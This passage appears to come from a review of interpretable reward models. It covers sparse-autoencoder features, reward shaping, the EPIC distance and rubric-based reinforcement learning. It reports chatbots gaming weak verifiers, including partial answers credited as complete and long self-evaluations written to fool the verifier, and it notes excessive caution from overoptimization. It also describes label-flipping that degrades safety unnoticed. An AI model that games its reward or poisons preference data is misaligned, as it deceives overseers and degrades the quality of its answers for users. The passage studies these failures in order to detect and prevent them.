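To test whether a developer can adjust SARM, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Rewards for good answers to safety prompts clearly rose, while the distribution of all other rewards hardly changed.

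Part of this result is arithmetic, since doubling $w_i$ adds $w_i z_i$ to the reward of every answer that activates the feature and leaves other rewards unchanged. The experiment also shows that the feature activates mainly on safe answers, including answers from a dataset that wasn't used to choose it. But the comparison group combines bad answers to safety prompts with every answer to all other prompts, so an increase in the rewards of some unsafe answers could easily go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether the change made the model choose the safe answer more often, and they didn't train a chatbot on the adjusted reward.

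### Probing a reward model with SAFER

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to inspect an existing reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two ordinary reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations three quarters of the way through its layers. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at once.

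To find the features related to safety, they compared how strongly each one fired on preferred and on rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features that got a 5. These features pick out the comparisons that matter most for safety. The researchers reversed the labels of a small share of these comparisons, and in a separate experiment removed a small share that seemed mislabelled. They trained a new reward model on each altered dataset and tested it on RewardBench. These are the results for the larger model:

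| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% of labels reversed, chosen with the features | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 5% of labels reversed at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 4% of comparisons removed, chosen with the features | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| 4% of comparisons removed at random | 94.3 | 92.7 |

The reversed labels are the strongest evidence in the paper that the features are related to safety. Reversing one comparison in twenty lowered the model's safety score by almost 20 points and did not lower its chat score. Selecting comparisons by GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings worked far less well. In the smaller model, it left safety at 91.9 and lowered chat to 76.8, whereas selecting them by features lowered safety to 71.8 and left chat at 91.3. Someone with access to a small part of the preference data could do the same damage, and a test of general chat quality would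 not detect it.

Cleaning has a much smaller benefit, beating random removal by about two points in the larger model and one in the smaller. Shi and colleagues found this benefit at every share of the data they tried, from 2% to 10%, so it is probably real.

They also tested one feature directly by multiplying its activity by five while the reward model scored 20 safety comparisons and 20 chat comparisons. The preferred answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety comparisons and 0.02 in the chat comparisons. So this feature affects the score, at least when amplified, but the test covers only one of the 16,384 features.

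### What the labels miss

A person can tell that a rubric score is wrong by reading the answer it rates. An autoencoder feature's value can't be wrong in this way, because the feature is defined only by what activates it, though its label can be wrong. How readable these rewards are therefore depends on the labels, which a language model wrote after seeing some examples.

Several labels in these papers describe their features poorly. SARM's "ethical considerations" feature also fires on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." From the label, a reader would think the feature's positive weight rewards ethical answers, but it may partly reward polite closing lines. GPT-4o nevertheless found "no clear deviations" from the theme. The same sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The label "risk-taking and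 consequences" could describe a responsible warning, which should have a positive weight, but the feature's examples encourage crime.

A feature's label can suggest the wrong sign. The top-ranked feature in SAFER is labeled as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes, but it fires more on the preferred answers, perhaps because refusals often mention the harmful content they refuse. GPT-4o's rating can't show whether the feature tracks unsafe content or refusals, because the scale gives both a 5.

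Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ones for 500 random features. More than 80% of the ratings were identical, and none differed by more than two points. This shows that people and GPT-4o judge the same examples similarly, but those examples may not represent everything that activates the feature. It is also much easier to agree on a rating of relevance than on a description.

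Some features have no label. Zhang and colleagues report that many fire rarely or never in the data they used for labelling. If a feature also never fires in the preference data, its weight gets no training signal, because the gradient for $w_i$ depends on the difference in $z_i$ between the two answers. Unless something else shrinks the weight, it stays near its random starting value. A chatbot trained on the reward could later produce unusual text that activates the feature, which would change the score by an arbitrary amount.

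### Switching features off

A better test of a label is to change the text or the feature and see the effect. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) do both for a bias towards formatted answers. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, where one answer had headings, bold text and lists and the other was plain. They found the ten features that most consistently fired more on the formatted version, and set them to zero while a reward model scored new answers. They did this with six reward models built on Llama, using autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original language model.

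Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on comparisons where the wrong answer was better formatted. It fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer was better formatted, and by 1.0 point where both had the same format. This is what one would expect if the features encoded a bias toward better formatting, because removing that bias should raise accuracy in the first case and lower it in the second. The same approach also undid the effect of polite phrases that the researchers had added to wrong answers.

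Sun and colleagues compared this with subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the network's activity, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. Their conclusion that sparse features are necessary goes too far, since Fein and colleagues removed single directions from $h$ and lost little accuracy. The alternative that Sun and colleagues tested was crude because it subtracted the same amount from every answer, even those without formatting.

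In all the examples, one of the format features fires on the asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic label is "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Someone who read only the label would think the feature was about content, which shows why the controlled pairs were worth making.

The role of a feature also varies between models. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features found in a Skywork model and switched them off in the Tulu reward model, accuracy rose by 28 points on comparisons where the wrong answer was well formatted, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on comparisons where the right answer was well formatted. The overall score fell by 6.5 points.

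### Good reasoning or a finished answer

It is easy to change a text's formatting without changing its words, but hard to change the quality of its reasoning that way. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs.

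The researchers measured how well the two groups separate with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 across all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and plotted those on a map. This increase alone doesn't show that the selected features are the features of good reasoning.

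The researchers chose features that separated good solutions from bad ones, then measured the separation on the same data. Because this is circular, they ran several checks. A simple classifier using only words and phrases ranked a good solution above a bad one 83% of the time, or 75% on held-out solutions. A classifier using only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer reached 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text barely separated the two groups.

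Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The evidence for "mostly" is a little thin, because the 70% figure varied a lot between splits of the data and each result comes from a single run. Differences in wording matter too, since the word-based classifier stayed at 83% after the researchers removed digits and answer formatting. But the checks show that the 0.79 can't be taken as evidence of reasoning quality. A reward with a positive weight on these features could teach a chatbot to box a final answer even when the answer is wrong.

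In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a more direct test. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they collected features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote reasoning-free text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed all the tests.

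Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect sparsity to favour fixed cues over varied behaviour. Suppose reasoning text always contains the word "wait", which adds 1 in one direction. The reasoning itself is equally strong but takes many forms, so it adds 0.1 in each of 100 directions. An autoencoder that keeps the ten largest values keeps the whole signal for "wait" but only nine of the hundred small values, which is 9% of the squared size of the reasoning signal. The model is simplified, but it suggests a problem for chatbot rewards, because most of what people want from a chatbot, such as honesty or good judgement, is varied behaviour.

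### Random features with good labels

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish learned features from nearly random ones. They gave an autoencoder random patterns and let training change each one only slightly. They then had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. The predictions were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for an autoencoder without the restriction. The two also scored about the same at editing facts in the model's output (0.73 restricted, 0.72 unrestricted). With tens of thousands of patterns, some will match a recognizable topic by chance. So an accurate label shows that a feature activates on a topic, but not that the network uses it as a unit.

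They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reconstructed the data reasonably well. The kind that SARM and SAFER use, which keeps the $K$ largest scores, did best, recovering 43%. The features it missed were mostly rare, and when all features were equally common, it recovered nearly all of them. Missing rare features matters for a reward because serious faults are often rare.

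Earlier work that Korznikov and colleagues cite found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights. Two SARM models trained this way could therefore give an answer similar scores based on different features.

### Frozen encoder, moving layers

SARM's features depend on about four billion parameters in earlier layers, and nobody can interpret how those parameters determine when a feature activates. Much of the evaluation happens in those layers. When Zhang and colleagues attached the encoder to layer 7 of the smaller model instead of layer 14, the overall score fell from 62.5 to 36.2.

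These layers also keep training on the preferences after the encoder is frozen, so SARM can have the same leakage as a concept bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues label the features using examples collected from the finished model, so the labels would reflect a large change in a feature's meaning but not a small one.

Sun and colleagues found signs that preference training changes the activity that autoencoders take as input. Their ready-made autoencoders reconstructed the activity of reward models well in the first ten layers, but much worse in later layers. SARM's encoder is at about layer 16 of 32. One could test whether it still suits the finished reward model by reattaching the decoder and measuring how well it reconstructs the activity.

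Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by training their autoencoder on a finished reward model. But the reward model still computes its score from its original activations rather than the autoencoder's features, so the explanation is post hoc and leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

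## What a readable reward costs, and what it reveals about behaviour

Rudin's evidence that readable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones comes from prediction with structured data (tables whose columns are meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests). She reports that simple models often predict about as well as deep networks on such data once someone has prepared the features properly.

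One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. A learned list of three rules about age, sex and past offences has similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

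Rudin's explanation is that several models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. She calls the models whose accuracy is within some margin of the best the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. That model can be difficult to find. Searching for the best short list of rules is computationally hard in general, but the algorithm that produced the three rules took less than a minute on the Florida data.

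### Does the argument carry over to rewards?

Reward learning produces large Rashomon sets. The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on the same comparisons were almost equally accurate, yet they often picked different answers. In prediction, two equally accurate models are nearly interchangeable as long as new cases resemble the old ones. But an agent training on a reward moves towards cases that the data never covered, so a readable reward that matches a network's accuracy could train a much better or much worse agent than the network does. Rudin's argument makes it likely that an accurate readable reward exists, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on it will behave well.

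A large Rashomon set also lets people choose between models, as Rudin points out. If ten readable rewards fit the comparisons equally well and three of them favour fast movement by a robot arm, an engineer can discard those three, whereas with ten networks the engineer would first have to find out which ones favour speed.

The case for opaque models is much stronger for images and text. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that a rule about a few pixels makes no sense. Her answer is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head and throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then classifies the bird by a weighted sum of the similarities. Prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. As with rubric rewards, a critic can object that only the last step is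 readable. Text also needs a network underneath, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. So the disagreement about text is partly about how much of the calculation a person must be able to read.

Showing that a readable reward doesn't worsen behaviour would require training agents on the best readable reward and the best network, with the same inputs and similar tuning effort, and finding that they behave equally well even after long training. Equal accuracy on held-out comparisons would not be enough. To show that worse behaviour is unavoidable, researchers would have to find a gap that remains when the readable model has good features and a modern learning algorithm. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 network, and the reward trees that did worse than networks on the aircraft tasks were grown with a similar greedy method.

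Rudin suggests a policy that would help to settle this, under which organizations introducing an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. For reward models, the report should include how agents behave when trained on the opaque model and on the readable ones.

### Two rewards with the same best behaviour

A readable reward may still mislead people about behaviour, because the agent maximises the return, not each reward separately. For example, suppose a corridor has three states, start, middle and goal. At the start the agent can wait or step to the middle, and from the middle it can step back or reach the goal, which ends the episode. The plain reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, and the discount factor is 0.9.

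Now give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell described this change, potential-based shaping, in 1999. With a potential of −20 for the middle and 0 for the other two states, the rewards are:

| Move | Plain reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
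| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18 | −18 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 30 |

With the rewards in the last column, walking to the goal earns −18 + 0.9 × 30 = 9, the same as the 0.9 × 10 = 9 it earns under the plain reward. A round trip earns −18 + 0.9 × 20 = 0, the same as waiting. So the agent gains nothing by avoiding the middle or by shuttling back and forth to collect the 20, though a reader of the column might conclude that it will do one or the other.

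This works for any potential, because the shaping terms cancel along a trajectory. Each state's potential enters once when the agent arrives and once, with the opposite sign and the same discount, when it leaves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first term on the right is 0 if the final state has potential 0, and it shrinks towards 0 in an episode that never ends. That leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's actions can't change because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore keeps all policies in the same order, however the environment responds to actions.

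The discount factor in the formula must match the agent's. An agent trained on the shaped corridor with a discount factor of 0.99 earns −18 + 0.99 × 20 = 1.8 for each round trip. Going back and forth forever is worth about 90, while going straight to the goal is worth 11.7. A person who reads the table correctly still needs to know the discount factor to tell whether the agent will reach the goal.

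In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider finite environments where the agent can reach every state. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. For example, suppose a button lights a red or a green lamp with equal probability. A reward of 10 for red and 0 for green is then equivalent to a reward of 5 for either. If someone rewires the button so that red comes up 90% of the time, the averages become 9 and 5, and the two rewards are no longer equivalent. Shaping preserves the order of policies even when these probabilities change.

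### Simplifying a reward before reading it

Learned rewards may well contain shaping. Jenner and Gleave point out that people give credit for partial progress, so a reward learned from their comparisons can be shaped even if they care only about the goal. They propose searching all the shaped versions of a learned reward for the simplest one and showing people that version.

Jenner and Gleave measure simplicity in two ways for the search. One measure is the average absolute reward, which is low when the reward is sparse, meaning close to 0 on most moves. The other is the average change between consecutive rewards, which is low when the reward is smooth. They also tried a logarithmic version of each. The program adjusts the potential by gradient descent to make the chosen measure as low as possible. It only has to query the learned reward, so that reward can be a network, a tree or anything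 else.

In the corridor, the absolute rewards add up to 68 in the shaped version and 10 in the plain one. The lowest possible total is 2.8, from potentials of 9 at the start and 10 in the middle. That version gives 0 for each step towards the goal, −0.9 for waiting and −1.9 for stepping back. It is arguably the easiest of the three to read, because the penalties mark the two moves the agent will avoid. But it has two nonzero entries and the plain version has only one, so the plain version could be simpler by a different measure. Jenner and Gleave accept that no single measure captures readability, and suggest showing people the best version under each measure.

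When simple rewards on 10 by 10 grids were hidden under shaping, the search recovered something close to the original each time, even when the shaping potential was random. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations were a harder test. The search made the goal somewhat easier to see in rewards learned from comparisons, but they still looked very noisy. Those learned from demonstrations differed from the true reward even more. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise.

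When Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward for the car task, the search returned a clean curve. The noise left in the learned rewards after shaping is therefore probably real error that no potential can remove.

Agents trained on equivalent rewards can still behave differently. The proof is about ideal learners, and Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make learning easier or harder. An agent that plans only one step ahead would never leave the start of the shaped corridor, because the first step gives a reward of −18. Someone who reads the simplified reward but trains the agent on the original may therefore see behaviour they would not have expected from the simplified version.

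### A distance that ignores shaping

Shaping also makes it hard to measure how similar two rewards are. Subtracting the columns of the corridor table gives differences of up to 20, although the two rewards have the same best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues addressed this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) with a distance called EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

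$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn at random from the same distribution and $A$ is a random action. If $r$ contains a shaping term, the three extra terms cancel it, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect it.

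In the paper's experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments. This makes EPIC useful for research where the true reward is known. Jenner and Gleave suggest that EPIC could still sort several learned rewards into groups when the true reward is unknown. For instance, it could show whether reward trees learned from two pilots differ in more than their shaping.

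The formula draws states at random, so it pairs states that never follow each other, such as a jet at distance 10 and the same jet at distance 60 one second later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where those rewards are inaccurate.

*STARC* (2023) proves a more basic limit, that for EPIC and similar distances a small value does not guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose two rewards for the corridor both give 1,000 for jumping from the start straight to the goal, which is impossible, but one gives 10 for stepping from the middle to the goal and the other gives −10. If the comparison includes the impossible jump, the two are almost perfectly correlated. One agent walks to the goal and the other never does. (Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse such an agent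 can do, but that limit grows with the size of the rewards.)

### One wrong entry

Impossible moves do no harm in practice, because no agent makes them. A wrong reward for a rare but possible state is worse. If the Chase reward is wrong at just one of the 6,100 combinations of whole-number distance and altitude, giving 5 instead of −40 at distance 60 and altitude 99, its correlation with the correct reward across all of them is still 0.9999, and hardly any comparison of ordinary flights would reveal the error. But perfect following earns 0 a step and the faulty state earns 5, so an agent that can get there quickly does best to fly there and stay.

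The average quality of a reward is thus a poor guide to the behaviour it produces. Training takes the agent to wherever the total reward is highest, so the behaviour depends on the reward in those places. Someone reading a reward tree should start with the leaves that have the highest rewards and ask whether an agent should spend all its time there. The best Chase tree had a suspicious leaf of this kind, whose reward was too high and came from a single recorded step. With a deep network, the engineer has to search for the highest-scoring inputs and may miss them.

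Language models show the same effect when training continues for too long. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of people's true preferences. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimising the learned reward beyond a certain point lowers the gold score. Miao and colleagues write that both scores usually rise together early in training, but later the chatbot exploits weaknesses in the reward model and develops habits such as repetition or excessive caution.

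Miao and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a readable reward. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, and answers that exploit the reward tend to lie far from those the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. They flag an answer if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and treat a growing share of flagged answers as a reason to stop training. The flag shows that an answer is unusual, but a person still has to read it to find out what went wrong.

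### Training against a readable rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward leaves less to exploit when people can read every criterion in it. They used medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A language model called the verifier judged whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with either a weak or a strong verifier. Three frontier models from different companies then judged the same answers on the same criteria.

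The researchers took the criteria that the chatbot's verifier marked as newly satisfied since the previous check, and defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these that all three judges rejected.

| Verifier | Agreement with judges, medical | Agreement with judges, science | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% | 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
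| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% | 92% | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

Although the verifier agreed with the judges on 83% of medical criteria, by the end of training about two thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved, because training had concentrated on the cases it got wrong. Larger chatbots with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in undeserved credit on the medical questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the chatbot trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

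The verifier's mistakes were simple. In about 36% of the 53,447 cases where it gave undeserved credit, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by stating one of two required facts. In another 35%, the answer only implied what was required or left it out. In the rest, the answer gave a related idea or matched only the general topic. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

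Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the judges. They have the chatbot write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the chatbot learns what the rubric asks for. Within each training run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the judges' scores. With the weak verifier, both the measure and the judges' scores peaked partway through training, while the reward kept rising almost to the end.

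The medical chatbot trained with the strong verifier also showed a second kind of failure, which the verifier's mistakes did not cause. The three frontier models compared its answers with those from before training. They preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without the rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

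The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Under such a rubric, adding three relevant facts and one false claim to an answer usually raises its score. During training, the share of criteria the chatbot satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second, and its answers became much longer.

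These results are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the weights would fix the problem. They also trained only once per setting and used only language models as judges. Even so, the gap between the trained chatbot (85.8%) and the original (78.4%) is too large to be explained by a few odd prompts.

The experiment suggests that being readable does not make a reward safe. Every criterion was in plain words and probably looked sensible. The fault was in what the rubrics left out, which a person can find only by adding up the weights by type, or by imagining the highest-scoring answer and asking whether anyone would want it.

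### Repairing a visible flaw

Defenders of readable rewards can reply that people can fix a flaw directly once they find it. The best evidence comes from Gaebler and colleagues, who found a reward for sycophancy among Gemma's weights and reduced the behaviour by penalising it. Rudin's work on the electrical grid supports the same point for prediction, since reading the models led to better data and then better models.

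The sycophancy experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the repair would last under it. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training may shift optimisation pressure to any behaviour the rubric omits. For instance, a sycophancy penalty could teach a chatbot to flatter users in ways the scorer doesn't detect.

A flaw in the reward is easiest to fix when it has its own weight, because someone can change that weight. An omission requires a new criterion, and someone has to notice the bad behaviour before they can add one. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a case in which chatbots wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier, and the developers added criteria against this. *RubricArmor* tries to prevent such problems by repairing defects in the rubrics before reinforcement learning begins.

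Other methods act during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which should make it harder for the chatbot to exploit one badly worded criterion. It can't correct an imbalance like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, because if 90% of the weight rewards added content, about 90% of the remaining weight will too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies which flaws do the most damage by deliberately giving a verifier known biases. It then compares how easily a chatbot discovers each bias and how far the chatbot can exploit it.

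### What people understand from an explanation

All of this assumes that people understand the reward they are reading, and few researchers have checked. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sets out how to check this for linear rewards, and distinguishes explanations through features from explanations through behaviour. Feature explanations show people all the weights, only the most important ones, or a few broader concepts that combine several features. Behaviour explanations show them the best and worst trajectories, the agent's actions in important situations, or how much each part of the reward contributes to the value of an action.

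Four proposed tests measure how well people understand a robot's decisions. People describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list, choose the trajectory the robot would prefer, and demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. The score for the first two is the number of features and rankings that the person and the robot share, divided by the number that either has. Suppose a robot uses distance and altitude and gives altitude more weight. A person who names distance and roll, and thinks distance matters more than roll, scores 0.2, because distance is the only item shared out of three features and two rankings.

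The last two tests matter because, as Sanneman and Shah point out, someone can know every weight and still be unable to work out the best plan. For example, a person could recite both lines of the Chase reward and still wrongly expect the agent never to fly below altitude 50.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compares a broad range of reward explanations in scenarios of varying complexity. Sanneman and Shah expected explanations based on features to work better for simple rewards in simple environments, and explanations based on behaviour to work better when there are many features, or when the features or the environment are hard to understand. They also expected people to understand less of either kind while doing a second task, such as monitoring another robot.

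An earlier experiment suggests that the two kinds of explanation may work best together. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people without expertise watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps of the agent's network, another saw bars that split the reward the agent expected from each action into types, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers scored people's understanding from their predictions of the agent's actions and their descriptions of how it chose them. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group. The bars alone may still have helped a little, since a small effect is easy to miss with roughly 30 people in each group. But the result is a reason not to assume that people will understand an agent as soon as they see its reward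 in parts.

The people in that study only had to understand the agent, but an engineer also has to correct it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) examines correction with a real robot arm. Participants either watch the arm carry out what it has learned or get an explanation that names the features it has learned too little about, and then they demonstrate the task again. The researchers learn a new reward from each person's demonstrations and measure how well the resulting behaviour scores under the true reward. A person who can't put the reward into words still does well on this measure if their demonstrations correct what the robot learned.
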